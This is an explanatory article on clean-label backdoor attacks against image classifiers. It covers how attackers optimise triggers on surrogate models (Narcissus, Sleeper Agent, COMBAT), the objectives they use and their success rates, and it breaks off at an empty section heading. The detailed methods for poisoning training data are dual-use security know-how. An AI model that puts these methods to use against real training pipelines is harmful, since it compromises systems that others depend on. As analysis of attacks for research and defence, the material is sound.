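# Clean-label backdoors with triggers optimized on a surrogate model

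## Clean-label backdoors and why a few poisoned images usually fail

A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in a machine-learning model. The model works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input carries a particular pattern, called the trigger, the model gives an answer that the attacker chose in advance. In image classification, that answer is a class, called the target class. If the target class is "bird", the model labels a photograph of a truck or a frog as "bird" when the trigger is added.

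*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a 2025 survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, lists several ways to plant a backdoor, including tampering with a finished model's weights and flipping single bits in a device's memory. Researchers have most often studied data poisoning, in which the attacker alters a small share of the training examples and the model learns the backdoor when the victim trains it on them. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), a benchmark paper, distinguishes backdoors from "triggerless" poisoning, where the attacker wants one particular test image misclassified and leaves that image untouched. A backdoor works on any image to which the attacker can add the trigger.

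### The attacker, the victim and the measurements

The attack requires a victim who trains on data from strangers. *NARCISSUS* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company that builds a face-recognition system from photographs supplied by many users. One user can alter their own photographs before submitting them, but can't alter anyone else's and may not know who else is in the set. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) considers images that an attacker posts online and a victim later scrapes. In both cases the attacker controls some of the training images and, later, the inputs to which the trigger is added, but not the training procedure or the network's architecture.

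The victim model is the network this training produces. It does not exist yet when the attacker prepares the images, so in most attacks the attacker computes the changes on their own network, called a surrogate model, and hopes they also work on the victim model.

The main measure is the attack success rate. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, define it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\left[f(T(x)) = t \mid y \neq t\right],$$

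where $f$ is the victim model, $T(x)$ is a test image with the trigger added, $y$ is the image's true class and $t$ is the target class. The condition $y \neq t$ matters. Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten equal classes. A tenth of its test images belong to the target class already, and counting them would credit an attack that did nothing with a success rate of about 10%. Some attacks aim at a single source class, say trucks, and their success rates cover only images from that class. That is an easier task than sending every other class to the target.

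Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test images without the trigger. If it drops, the victim may discard the model. Zeng and colleagues argue for also tracking target-class accuracy, the accuracy on clean images of the target class, because damage to one class in ten barely changes the overall average.

Attackers also limit how much they change each image. Pixel values run from 0 to 255 in each color channel, and the usual perturbation budget of 16/255 lets no value change by more than 16. This budget normally applies only to the training images. Many attackers make the trigger stronger at test time because they assume incoming images are inspected less closely than training data. In experiments by Turner and colleagues, wherever a faint trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time, this test-time amplification to full strength raised the rate to nearly 100%.

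Researchers report the number of poisoned images as a share of either the whole training set (the global poison rate) or the target class (the target-class poison rate). CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each class, so 25 poisoned images are 0.05% of the training set and 0.5% of the target class. Souri and colleagues give the global rate, while Turner and colleagues mostly give the target-class rate, so claims of "low" poison rates are hard to compare at a glance.

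### What a correct label does to the trigger

The classic backdoor attack, BadNets, is dirty-label. The attacker stamps a small pattern on images from other classes and changes their labels to the target class, so that a truck with a checkered corner, for example, is labeled "bird". The pattern is the only feature that explains the label across all the poisoned images, so the network learns it quickly. When Turner and colleagues reproduced the attack on CIFAR-10, about 75 poisoned images were enough for it to work.

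Anyone who looks at a mislabeled truck can see the mistake. Turner and colleagues showed that such poisoned images are easy to find. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each image fit its label. The 300 worst fits contained around 20 of the poisoned images, while a random 300 would contain fewer than one on average.

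A clean-label attack gets around this inspection by altering only images that already belong to the target class and leaving their labels alone. The obvious version applies BadNets only to birds, stamping the pattern on some of them and keeping the label "bird". This barely works, and in experiments by Turner and colleagues, poisoning 1,250 of a class's 5,000 images pushed the success rate past 50% for only one class.

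A few clean-label poisoned images usually fail because the network can predict their labels from the images' ordinary features, which leaves almost no error for the trigger to reduce. Training adjusts the network in small steps to reduce a loss, which measures how badly its prediction fits the label. The usual loss for classification is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the labeled class, and the correction to that class's score is $1-p$. If the network already recognizes a bird stamped with the trigger with $p = 0.99$, the correction is 0.01. A stamped truck mislabeled "bird", to which the network gives $p = 0.01$, produces a correction of 0.99, about a hundred times as large.

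*Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a competition between the trigger and the image's natural features. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) explains why wrong labels help in much the same way, and uses that explanation to choose which images to poison. Even within the target class, some images are odd and hard to learn, so adding the trigger to them should work better than adding it to images picked at random.

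Changing the labels of poisoned images can make a backdoor attack much more successful. With 25 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues measured a success rate of 88.12% for BadNets with changed labels and 2.60% with correct labels. For Blend, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole picture, the rates were 77.99% and 1.40%. Changing the labels was not enough on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, where both attacks had success rates below 1% with 50 mislabeled images.

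### Three ways of changing the image around the trigger

If the image's own features crowd out the trigger, an attacker can weaken those features. This is label-consistent poisoning, the method of Turner and colleagues. In its more effective form the attacker takes a correctly labeled image $x$ and looks for a nearby image that a separately trained network finds as hard as possible to classify:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x', y, \theta).$$

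Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, $\theta$ is that network's parameters, and $\varepsilon$ is the maximum change. The result still looks like a bird to a person. The attacker then stamps the trigger on it. Alternatively, the attacker can use an image generator to blend the bird slightly toward another class. With a fully visible trigger, 75 images made with the first method gave more than 50% success on half of the classes. With fainter triggers, the attack on the one class tested needed about 300 images.

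Two of their checks support the explanation as well as the method. They followed the loss on 300 poisoned images during training, with and without the trigger. The loss was as low as for clean images when the trigger was present, but stayed high to the end of training when it was absent, so the network had never learned to recognize those images by their content. They also tried random noise in place of the computed change. A little noise helped the attack, but a lot ruined it. They think heavy noise leaves nothing recognizable in the picture, so the network learns to use the trigger only when it has no other features to rely on. That association would then be too weak to override the content of a clear photograph of a truck.

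Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, kept the trigger out of the training data altogether. They borrowed feature collision from triggerless poisoning. A network's later layers turn an image into a list of numbers, its features, and the final layer sorts images by those numbers. The attacker pastes a patch on a source image to get $\tilde{s}$, then searches for a poisoned image $z$ that looks like a target-class image $t$ but has nearly the features of $\tilde{s}$:

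$$\min_z \|f(z) - f(\tilde{s})\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - t\|_\infty < \varepsilon,$$

where $f$ now stands for the features and $\varepsilon$ is 16 on the 0–255 scale. The victim's final layer learns to put $z$ in the target class, and patched source images, which sit close to $z$ in feature space, tend to land there too. In two-class tests, 100 such images added to 800 clean ones cut the accuracy on patched source images from 98.7% to 43.7%.

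That result depends on the victim starting from a pretrained network that the attacker knows and retraining only its last layer. When Saha and colleagues let the victim retrain three layers, the attack weakened, and the victim's model classified 64.6% of patched source images correctly, compared with 50.4% when only the last layer was retrained. They attributed this to the network's greater freedom to adjust its weights. The attack also worked much better against one source class than against many. It succeeded 69.3% of the time for a single source in a 20-class test and 30.7% of the time for all the others together.

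Gradient matching, the method behind Sleeper Agent, drops the assumption of a fixed feature extractor. Ideally the attacker would pick changes such that a network trained on them from scratch sends patched source images to the target class, but solving that exactly would mean differentiating through an entire training run. Souri and colleagues approximate it. A gradient gives the direction in which an example moves the network's parameters during training. They compute, on the surrogate, the gradient that would teach the network to misread patched images, and alter the poisoned images until their own gradient points the same way. The quantity to minimize is

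$$\mathcal{A} = 1 - \frac{\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}}{\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\|\,\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\|},$$

which is zero when the two directions coincide. Ordinary training on the correctly labeled images then does the attacker's work. Two additions matter a great deal: choosing the images with the largest gradients, and retraining the surrogate on the poisoned data several times along the way. With 500 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, they raised the success rate from 33.95% to 85.27%. At 50 images the full method managed 24.71%.

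Two later studies compared the three attacks on CIFAR-10. Souri and colleagues trained victim models from scratch with 500 poisoned images and a perturbation budget of 16/255. They tested one source class at a time and averaged the results over three architectures. Zeng and colleagues allowed 25 poisoned images.

| Attack | 500 images (Souri and colleagues) | 25 images (Zeng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
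| Label-consistent poisoning | 3.66% | 3.21% |
| Hidden Trigger | 4.09% | 4.87% (one source class) |
| Sleeper Agent | 80.47% | 6.00% (one source class) |

Both teams were comparing older methods with their own, partly under conditions the older methods weren't designed for. Souri and colleagues, for instance, had to fade the label-consistent images until the changes fit the budget. But the poor results in the 25-image column are hard to attribute to these conditions alone, since Sleeper Agent also does badly there and Souri and colleagues had already reported a steep drop in its success at 50 images.

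### How much poison an arbitrary trigger needs

All three attacks use an arbitrary trigger and compute only the changes to the poisoned images. Turner and colleagues use a black-and-white corner pattern, Saha and colleagues a block of random colors, and Souri and colleagues a small colorful patch.

Zeng and colleagues measured what happens when an attacker compensates for this by poisoning more images. On CIFAR-10 they gradually raised the target-class poison rate for the clean-label versions of BadNets and Blend and for label-consistent poisoning. None of the three did well below 1%, and they did not all pass 90% success until the rate reached about 70%, or 3,500 of the class's 5,000 images. By then accuracy on the target class, bird, had fallen from 94% to around 85%, while every other class stayed above 89%. A victim who checked accuracy class by class would have noticed the drop.

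The drop occurs because, when most of the birds in the training set carry the trigger, the network can learn the trigger instead of the bird and then fail on birds without it. Turner and colleagues had earlier poisoned every image in a class, and their model then misclassified every image of that class that lacked the trigger.

The 70% figure is not a fixed threshold for clean-label attacks. It excludes Hidden Trigger and Sleeper Agent, which target one source class at a time. It also seems inconsistent with the original results for label-consistent poisoning. Turner and colleagues counted that attack a success from 300 images, 6% of the class, though they used a different network, measured the budget differently and did not require the attack to reach 90%. In both sets of results, 25 images were far too few. Zeng and colleagues attributed the failures to the arbitrary trigger, which has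 no connection to the target class until training creates one. In their own attack, Narcissus, they computed the trigger from the target class instead.

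## The case for a trigger that points into the target class

The trigger in Narcissus, an attack by Zeng and colleagues, is a pattern that a network already treats as strong evidence of the target class. The attacker computes this pattern, adds it to a few images of that class and changes nothing else. A victim model should need to learn very little before it responds to such a pattern, so a few images should be enough to plant the backdoor.

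### One pattern for the whole class

Suppose for the moment that the attacker has a trained classifier $f$ and a set $D_t$ of images from the target class $t$. The trigger $\delta$ is a grid of numbers, the same size as an image, that the attacker adds to the pixel values. Zeng and colleagues choose it by solving

$$\min_{\delta}\; \sum_{x \in D_t} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\, t\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \delta \in \Delta.$$

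If the target class is "bird", $\mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta), t)$ is the loss on a bird photograph with the pattern added. The loss is small when the network gives "bird" a high probability. The sum runs over all the attacker's bird photographs, and $\Delta$ is the set of patterns the attacker may use. In the main experiments, $\Delta$ contains every pattern that changes no pixel value by more than 16/255.

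The same $\delta$ has to lower the loss on thousands of different bird photographs, so it can't depend on the details of any one of them. Label-consistent poisoning instead computes a separate change for each image, which can exploit incidental details such as a dark branch behind the bird. Zeng and colleagues think of the shared $\delta$ as the most robust and representative feature of the target class.

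The search also uses no images from other classes. To get a truck classified as a bird, Narcissus starts with images of birds and looks for a pattern that raises the network's confidence that they are birds, rather than starting with trucks and looking for a pattern that changes their classification. Zeng and colleagues expect the same pattern to pull trucks, frogs and ships toward "bird" as well. The formula doesn't guarantee this, so it has to be tested.

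A classifier with only four input values shows what the search finds. Let the target margin be the score of the target class minus the score of its closest rival, and suppose it equals $w \cdot x$ with

$$w = (2,\,-1,\,0.5,\,-0.5).$$

The classifier chooses the target class when the margin is positive. Adding a trigger changes the margin by $w \cdot \delta$. If the attacker may change each value by at most $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the best trigger moves every value by the full amount in the direction of its weight:

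$$\delta^* = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w) = (0.1,\,-0.1,\,0.1,\,-0.1), \qquad w \cdot \delta^* = 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.4.$$

A trigger that brightens everything by 0.1 uses the same budget but raises the margin by only $0.2 - 0.1 + 0.05 - 0.05 = 0.1$, because the second and fourth changes now lower it.

The difference becomes much larger with more pixels. Suppose an image has $d$ values and all the weights are the same size. The best trigger adds $d$ small contributions with the same sign. With random signs, the contributions mostly cancel, leaving a total equal to about $\sqrt{d}$ of them, which is as likely to hurt as to help. A CIFAR-10 image has $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ values, so in this simplified model the best trigger has about 55 times the effect of a typical random one, although neither would be easy to see.

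In a linear classifier, a trigger $\delta$ adds the same amount, $w \cdot \delta$, to every image's score, so a trigger computed on birds works equally well on trucks. Deep networks aren't linear, so a trigger's effect depends on the image it is added to, and one that works on birds could in principle do nothing to a truck.

### Why the direction should carry over to another network

The best network for this search would be the finished victim model, which Zeng and colleagues call the oracle. They introduce it only to make the goal precise, since the victim has not yet trained it when the attacker computes the trigger. In practice, the attacker replaces $f$ with a surrogate model, $f_{\text{sur}}$, and solves the same problem.

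This substitution is a much bigger step in Narcissus than in Sleeper Agent, whose surrogate is trained on images of all the victim's classes. The Narcissus attacker has images of the target class but may not know what the other classes are.

Zeng and colleagues give a geometric reason why the substitution should still work. A classifier divides the space of possible images into one region per class. A pattern designed to push truck images over the border into the bird region depends on where that border lies, and so on what the network has learned about trucks. Narcissus moves images already in the bird region further in. In their view, this inward direction depends mainly on where the bird images cluster and much less on the borders. Triggers optimized on two networks that have learned similar things about birds should therefore be similar, even if one network has learned to tell birds from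 trucks and the other to tell birds from lamps.

The small example can show both the strength of this argument and its weak point. The margin is a difference between two scores, so its weights are also a difference. Let the bird score have weights $(1.5, -1, 0.5, 0)$ and the truck score $(-0.5, 0, 0, 0.5)$. Subtracting gives the $w$ used above. Now suppose the surrogate has the same weights for birds but has never seen a truck, and its closest rival class is "lamp", with weights $(0.5, -0.2, 0.8, 0.2)$. Its margin has weights

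$$w_{\text{sur}} = (1,\,-0.8,\,-0.3,\,-0.2),$$

and the trigger computed from it is $(0.1, -0.1, -0.1, -0.1)$. One sign, the third, is wrong for the victim model. The trigger still raises the victim's margin by 0.3, compared with 0.4 for the ideal trigger.

The trigger still works because only the signs of the weights matter, and the sign it got wrong belongs to a feature that barely affects the victim's decision. A wrong sign on the first value would have reduced the gain from 0.4 to zero. The inward direction therefore depends on the other classes. The loss in the Narcissus objective compares the target class with the surrogate's other classes, whichever target images are used. The argument holds only if networks agree about the features that matter most for the target class.

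Zeng and colleagues use this account to explain why their triggers kept working when the surrogate and the victim model had different architectures and training data. They did not separately measure how far the direction moves when the other classes change, so their success rates support the account only indirectly.

### From public images to a poisoned training set

To build the surrogate, the attacker needs more than bird photographs, because a network can't learn what distinguishes birds if it sees nothing else. Zeng and colleagues add public out-of-distribution data, meaning images for a similar task that come from a different source than the victim's training set. They assume the attacker knows roughly what the victim is building, since organizations that collect data from the public often announce its purpose. Someone who contributes to a face-recognition dataset, for instance, could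 scrape other faces from the internet. Those pictures may show people the victim's model will never have to recognize, in different light and against different backgrounds.

In their experiments, Zeng and colleagues paired each victim's dataset with a separate public one. They used Tiny-ImageNet as the public data for attacks on CIFAR-10, CelebA (celebrity faces) for attacks on PubFig (a smaller set of photographs of public figures), and Caltech-256 (everyday objects and animals) for attacks on Tiny-ImageNet. They report that the two datasets in each pair share no classes.

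The attacker first trains the surrogate on the public data until training converges, which gives it general-purpose detectors for edges, textures and shapes. The attacker then briefly trains it on target-class images, for five passes in the main experiments. Zeng and colleagues found that the search for a trigger took many more steps without this second stage, because the surrogate had never learned what set the target class apart.

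The researchers report that training on both sets of images at once would have worked about as well. They split training into two stages for convenience, because an attacker who wants to switch the target class from birds to cats can keep the network trained on public data and repeat only the short second stage.

Next comes the search for the trigger. The attacker freezes the surrogate's weights and starts with a blank pattern. In each step they add the current pattern to a batch of target-class images and calculate how the average loss would change if each value in the pattern went slightly up or down. They then move every value in the direction that lowers the loss:

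$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{Proj}_{\Delta}\left(\delta - \alpha\,\nabla_\delta \bar{\mathcal{L}}\right).$$

Here $\bar{\mathcal{L}}$ is the average loss on the batch and $\alpha$ is the step size. The update works like a training step, except that it changes the pattern and keeps the network fixed. The projection $\mathrm{Proj}_{\Delta}$ returns the pattern to the permitted set whenever a step takes it outside. For the usual budget, this means clipping each value, so 20/255 becomes 16/255.

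In the four-value example, suppose each step adds $0.06\,w$ to the trigger. The first step gives $(0.12, -0.06, 0.03, -0.03)$, and clipping reduces the first value to 0.1. The second step brings the second value to its limit. After four steps the trigger is $(0.1, -0.1, 0.1, -0.1)$, the best one the limit allows. The values with the largest weights in magnitude reach the limit first, and later steps change only the others.

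The method enforces the budget only in the projection step, so an attacker can change the constraints on the trigger without changing anything else. In one variant, Zeng and colleagues restrict the trigger to smooth patterns that one type of detector has trouble spotting. In another, they confine it to a small square for use in front of a camera.

The attacker then adds the finished trigger to a few randomly chosen target-class images, leaves their labels unchanged and submits them to the victim. Unlike Sleeper Agent, this attack requires no further computation for each image.

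At test time, the attacker adds the trigger to an input at three times its original strength, so a pattern that changed training images by up to 16/255 changes test images by up to 48/255. Zeng and colleagues expect this to go unnoticed because test inputs arrive online and systems such as self-driving cars must respond to them immediately. Tripling the trigger can determine whether the attack succeeds. In the example, a truck starts with a target margin of $-1$. The best trigger raises the margin to $-0.6$, so the classifier still does not label the truck "bird". At triple strength, the trigger raises the margin to $0.2$, and the classifier labels the truck "bird". Tripling the uniform shift raises the margin only to $-0.7$.

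### What the poisoned images add

Narcissus makes poisoned images easier to classify. This does not fit easily with the usual explanation for why clean-label attacks fail, which is that a network learns little from images it already recognizes. Turner and colleagues made their poisoned images harder to classify for that reason. If the Narcissus trigger raises the probability of "bird" on a poisoned photograph from 0.99 to 0.995, the correction the network receives from that photograph halves, from 0.01 to 0.005.

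The answer of Zeng and colleagues is that their trigger, unlike an arbitrary one, is aligned with the target class from the start. The linear classifier makes this concrete. Suppose it learns by the standard logistic rule for two classes. One training step on a poisoned image $x+\delta$ then changes the weights by $\eta(1-p)(x+\delta)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $p$ is the probability of the target class. As a result, the trigger's effect on the margin, $w \cdot \delta$, grows by

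$$\eta(1-p)\left(x \cdot \delta + \|\delta\|^2\right).$$

The term $\|\delta\|^2$ is 0.04 for both the optimized trigger and the uniform shift, because each changes all four values by 0.1. If we ignore $x \cdot \delta$, which varies from picture to picture, the classifier learns the optimized trigger no faster than the uniform shift, and perhaps slightly more slowly, since $1-p$ is smaller. The optimized trigger's advantage is that it already raises the margin by 0.4 before any poisoning, while the uniform shift raises it by only 0.1.

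A deep network can develop new features during training, so it may not behave like this example. Still, the example raises the question of how much the poisoned images add if the head start is large. In their conclusion, Zeng and colleagues list the attack's strength at such low poison rates among the things that theoretical research should explain.

### Results on three datasets

The detailed results are in the April 2022 preprint. Zeng and colleagues published the final version in November 2023 at ACM CCS, a computer-security conference. Both abstracts give a poison rate of 0.05% of the training set, but the share of the target class changed from 0.5% to "less than 0.5%". More informatively, the CCS abstract mentions both kinds of data the attacker uses, examples from the target class and public data. The preprint's abstract mentions only the target-class examples, although the method used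 both. Good First Issue's *reds-lab/Narcissus*, a listing of the code released with the CCS paper, repeats the preprint's best-known result of 99.89% success with three images.

That result comes from PubFig, which has 12,454 training photographs of 83 people. The other two datasets are CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images. Zeng and colleagues chose one target class in each dataset: "bird" for CIFAR-10, the singer Miley Cyrus for PubFig and "bullfrog" for Tiny-ImageNet. They used ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier, as both the victim model and the surrogate, and averaged the results over three runs.

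The table gives the attack success rates from the preprint.

| Attack | Labels of poisoned images | CIFAR-10, 25 images | PubFig, 3 images | Tiny-ImageNet, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | Correct | 97.36% | 99.89% | 85.81% |
| Label-consistent poisoning | Correct | 3.21% | 0.15% | 1.72% |
| BadNets | Correct | 2.60% | 0.00% | 0.23% |
| Blend | Correct | 1.40% | 1.55% | 0.52% |
| Hidden Trigger (one source class) | Correct | 4.87% | 0.00% | 2.51% |
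| Sleeper Agent (one source class) | Correct | 6.00% | 0.00% | 4.00% |
| BadNets | Changed | 88.12% | 0.00% | 0.39% |
| Blend | Changed | 77.99% | 30.17% | 0.47% |

Zeng and colleagues tested Hidden Trigger and Sleeper Agent on images from only one source class. They tested Narcissus and the other methods on images from every class except the target. Hidden Trigger and Sleeper Agent failed even though their task was easier.

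The older attacks also used more information, since their surrogates were trained on images from all the victim's classes, and Zeng and colleagues call the comparison unfair to Narcissus for that reason. But nobody had designed the older attacks for so few images. The table is good evidence that they fail with 3 to 50 images, but much weaker evidence of how they compare with Narcissus under the conditions they were designed for.

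The poisoned models kept almost all their ordinary accuracy:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, unpoisoned model | Clean accuracy, Narcissus | Target-class accuracy, unpoisoned model | Target-class accuracy, Narcissus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.59% | 95.20% | 93.60% | 94.10% |
| PubFig | 93.64% | 93.28% | 96.87% | 95.62% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 64.82% | 64.65% | 70.00% | 70.00% |

Narcissus lowers overall accuracy by 0.17 to 0.39 percentage points, which a victim would not notice, and accuracy on the target class doesn't stand out either. By contrast, clean-label attacks with arbitrary triggers needed so many poisoned bird images to pass 90% success that the model became visibly worse at recognizing ordinary birds.

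Blend is the most useful comparison for judging how much optimizing the trigger helps Narcissus, because both attacks spread a pattern over the whole image. Most of the older attacks use a small patch, so the shape of the trigger could also explain why their results differ. Blend's pattern changed pixel values by up to 51/255, both in training and at test time, while the Narcissus pattern was weaker, at 16/255 in training and 48/255 at test time. With correct labels, Blend succeeded 1.40% of the time on CIFAR-10 and Narcissus 97.36%. Size and strength can't account for a difference that large, so the choice of pattern is the likeliest explanation.

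Narcissus makes a smaller change than the patch attacks when measured by the largest change to any single pixel, but not always when measured by the total change to the image. Zeng and colleagues use the first measure when they describe their trigger as the smaller change, since the patches alter pixel values by up to 255/255 at test time. But a patch covers only part of the image. On a CIFAR-10 image, changing all 1,024 pixels by 48/255 makes the same total change as turning about 193 pixels from black to white, a square of roughly 14 by 14. A patch smaller than that changes the image less in total, although a person would spot it more easily.

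Narcissus beat both dirty-label attacks, which is perhaps the most surprising result in the table. Its lead was narrow on CIFAR-10 and far wider on PubFig and Tiny-ImageNet.

Zeng and colleagues suggest two reasons why Narcissus worked so easily on PubFig. Faces resemble one another more than birds and trucks do, so it should be easier to find a pattern that strongly indicates one person without conflicting with the features of the others. The images are also larger, with 150,528 values each, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, and the attacker can use all of them. By the rough $\sqrt{d}$ rule, the best trigger's advantage over a random one would rise from 55-fold to about 390-fold.

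The other triggers failed on PubFig for a simpler reason. The victim's training made 60 passes over the data, so the three poisoned images appeared 180 times, which gives an arbitrary trigger few chances to become associated with a class on any dataset. On CIFAR-10, with 25 poisoned images and 200 passes, poisoned images appeared 5,000 times.

This can't explain Tiny-ImageNet, where poisoned images appeared 10,000 times and the older triggers still failed. The training pipelines may have contributed. All three included random changes to the images, which generally make a trigger harder to memorize. These changes included rotations for PubFig and Tiny-ImageNet but not for CIFAR-10. Rotation moves a corner patch and distorts an image-wide pattern, so it could have weakened the older attacks on the two datasets where changing the labels helped least. Zeng and colleagues did not test this separately,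 but their own trigger worked despite the rotations.

The poison rates are also less uniform than the abstracts suggest. Tiny-ImageNet has only 500 training images per class, so a person who reviewed only the photographs labeled "bullfrog" would find the trigger in 50 of them, or 10%. The 25 poisoned birds in CIFAR-10 are 0.5% of their class, and the three poisoned photographs in PubFig are about 2% of a class of average size. The global poison rate stays at or below 0.05% on every dataset because each has many images in other classes.

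Finally, each column covers only one target class. Zeng and colleagues write that an attacker can choose any target class, and the method doesn't restrict the choice. But Turner and colleagues found that the success of label-consistent poisoning varied considerably from class to class. With one class per dataset, averaged over three runs, we can't tell whether birds and bullfrogs are typical.

### A trigger in front of a camera

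All these tests add the trigger directly to image files. Zeng and colleagues also tried a physical version, in which the trigger appears in the scene and a camera records it. This is harder for the attacker because the camera changes colors and loses detail in ways the attacker doesn't know in advance. The trigger can also appear at any angle, in any part of the picture and against any background.

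An image-wide pattern is impractical here, since nobody can add a few units of brightness to every point in a room. Zeng and colleagues confined the trigger to a square of 8 by 8 pixels, for Tiny-ImageNet images of 64 by 64. That is one sixty-fourth of the picture. They then changed the search so that the patch would work under many different conditions. In symbols, the attacker minimizes

$$\sum_{x \in D_t} \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(f_{\text{sur}}(\tau(x,\delta)),\, t\right)\right],$$

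where $\tau(x,\delta)$ is the image with the patch in it after a random choice of position, rotation and shift in hue. The average over these choices, $\mathbb{E}_{\tau}$, gives the method its name, expectation over transformation. It is a common technique for attacks on finished models. A patch that works only when it is upright and in the top left corner gets a poor average, so the search moves toward patterns that still resemble the target class when they are turned, displaced or discolored.

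The test compared this patch with two others, a plain white square and a square of random noise. For each of the three, Zeng and colleagues pasted the patch at a random place and angle on 50 bullfrog images and trained a ResNet-18 on the result. They then displayed each trigger on an iPhone 13, held it in view of a camera and checked the corresponding model's predictions. They did not amplify the trigger, because an attacker cannot control the exact pixel values a camera records.

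According to Zeng and colleagues, only the optimized patch made the model trained on it output "bullfrog". The comparisons with a white square and random noise make it unlikely that any small bright object would have had the same effect, or that 50 patched images are enough to teach a model any patch.

But the evidence consists of screenshots and a video. The preprint gives no success rate and doesn't report how many objects, distances, angles or lighting conditions the test covered, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work in front of a camera but not how often. The preprint's description of the search also contains an error, since the patch and the blank padding around it add up to 62 pixels per side, but the images are 64 pixels wide.

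*Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* (2024), a study of physical triggers in face recognition, defines such triggers as natural objects within a scene. The Narcissus patch is a computed pattern on a phone screen, and anyone nearby could notice it. It may be just as noticeable in the training images, because the preprint states no limit on how far the patch may change the pixels it covers. The 50 bullfrog images may be correctly labeled and still contain a strange colored square.

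The definition of a physical trigger also affects which attack counts as the first. Zeng and colleagues present Narcissus as the first clean-label backdoor to work robustly in the physical world. The 2026 successor to the face-recognition study, *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, still describes existing physical attacks as dirty-label and defines physical triggers as natural objects, which would exclude the Narcissus patch.

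*Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* uses 21,238 face images collected with seven common accessories as triggers. Success depended on the poisoning method, the accessory, and which person the model was supposed to mistake for which other. If physical triggers in general are that sensitive to the setting, a video with one patch and one target class is weak evidence for how Narcissus would perform with other patches and target classes.

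## The case for training the trigger against a poisoned surrogate

The Narcissus attacker computes the trigger on a network trained only on clean images. The victim model trains on images that carry the trigger, and this training changes how it responds to the trigger. *COMBAT* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, AAAI 2024) therefore evaluates a trigger by its effect on a model that has already learned from it.

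The four-value classifier from the previous section shows how a clean surrogate can miss a useful trigger. Its weights are $w = (2, -1, 0.5, -0.5)$, and the attacker may change each input value by 0.1. The trigger $\delta = (0.1, 0.1, -0.1, 0.1)$ changes the target margin by $0.2 - 0.1 - 0.05 - 0.05 = 0$, so a search guided by the clean classifier would reject it. Suppose the classifier then trains on target-class inputs that carry this trigger, and that this adds ten times the trigger to the weights (ignoring what the images themselves contribute). The weights become $(3, 0, -0.5, 0.5)$, and the trigger now raises the margin by 0.4, as much as the best possible trigger does on the clean classifier.

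In this linear example, the trigger chosen with the clean surrogate would still work better because of its head start. But deep networks can learn some patterns much faster than others, and an attacker has to train a network on the patterns to find out which.

The best trigger is hard to find because it depends on the victim model, which in turn depends on the trigger. Souri and colleagues had already retrained Sleeper Agent's surrogate on poisoned images, but they kept the trigger patch fixed. COMBAT updates the trigger as the surrogate learns.

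### Two networks trained in turn

The attacker trains a surrogate classifier $f_\theta$ and a generator $g_\phi$. The generator takes an image and produces a noise pattern for it, with values between $-1$ and $1$. The triggered image is roughly

$$G_\phi(x) = x + \varepsilon\, g_\phi(x),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Huynh and colleagues also filter the finest detail out of the noise and blur the result slightly, because one type of detector looks for such detail.

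Training runs through the data in small batches, with two steps per batch. In the first step the attacker uses the current generator to poison some of the batch's target-class images, then updates the surrogate to reduce

$$\sum_{\text{clean}} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) + \sum_{\text{poisoned}} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(G_\phi(x)),\, t\big).$$

Here $t$ is again the target class. This step imitates the victim's training.

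In the second step the attacker freezes the surrogate and updates the generator to reduce

$$\sum_{x} \Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(G_\phi(x)),\, t\big) + \lambda_1 \|\varepsilon\, g_\phi(x)\|_2 + \lambda_2\, \mathcal{L}\big(h(G_\phi(x)),\, y\big)\Big].$$

This sum covers images from every class. The first term, the attack loss, is small when the surrogate classifies triggered trucks and frogs as "bird". The size penalty keeps the noise faint. The avoidance loss uses a separate, fixed classifier $h$ trained on clean data. This loss is small when $h$ still assigns the triggered image to its true class $y$.

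Huynh and colleagues added the avoidance loss because the generator otherwise learned to produce noise that fools any ordinary classifier, poisoned or not. Without the loss, the triggers succeeded 91.29% of the time against a CIFAR-10 model trained on no poisoned images. Adding it cut that rate to 6.60%, while the triggers succeeded 97.73% of the time against a poisoned model. In terms of the four-value example, the avoidance loss steers the generator toward triggers that have little effect before training and a large effect after it. A search on a clean surrogate alone can't do this because it doesn't measure a trigger's effect after training.

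The triggers are input-dependent, and the attacker keeps the generator to make new noise for each image at test time. The victim has never trained on these new patterns, so the backdoor works only if they share features with the patterns in the training set. The alternating steps favor shared features because the surrogate learns from a few triggered birds, and the generator then has to produce noise that the same surrogate recognizes on trucks and frogs.

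One generator can also target several classes. In one variant, it takes the desired label along with the image, and the attacker poisons images from all ten CIFAR-10 classes without changing their labels. The attacker can then choose any class as the target at test time. This variant reached a 99.07% success rate with 92.48% clean accuracy.

### What the alternation achieves

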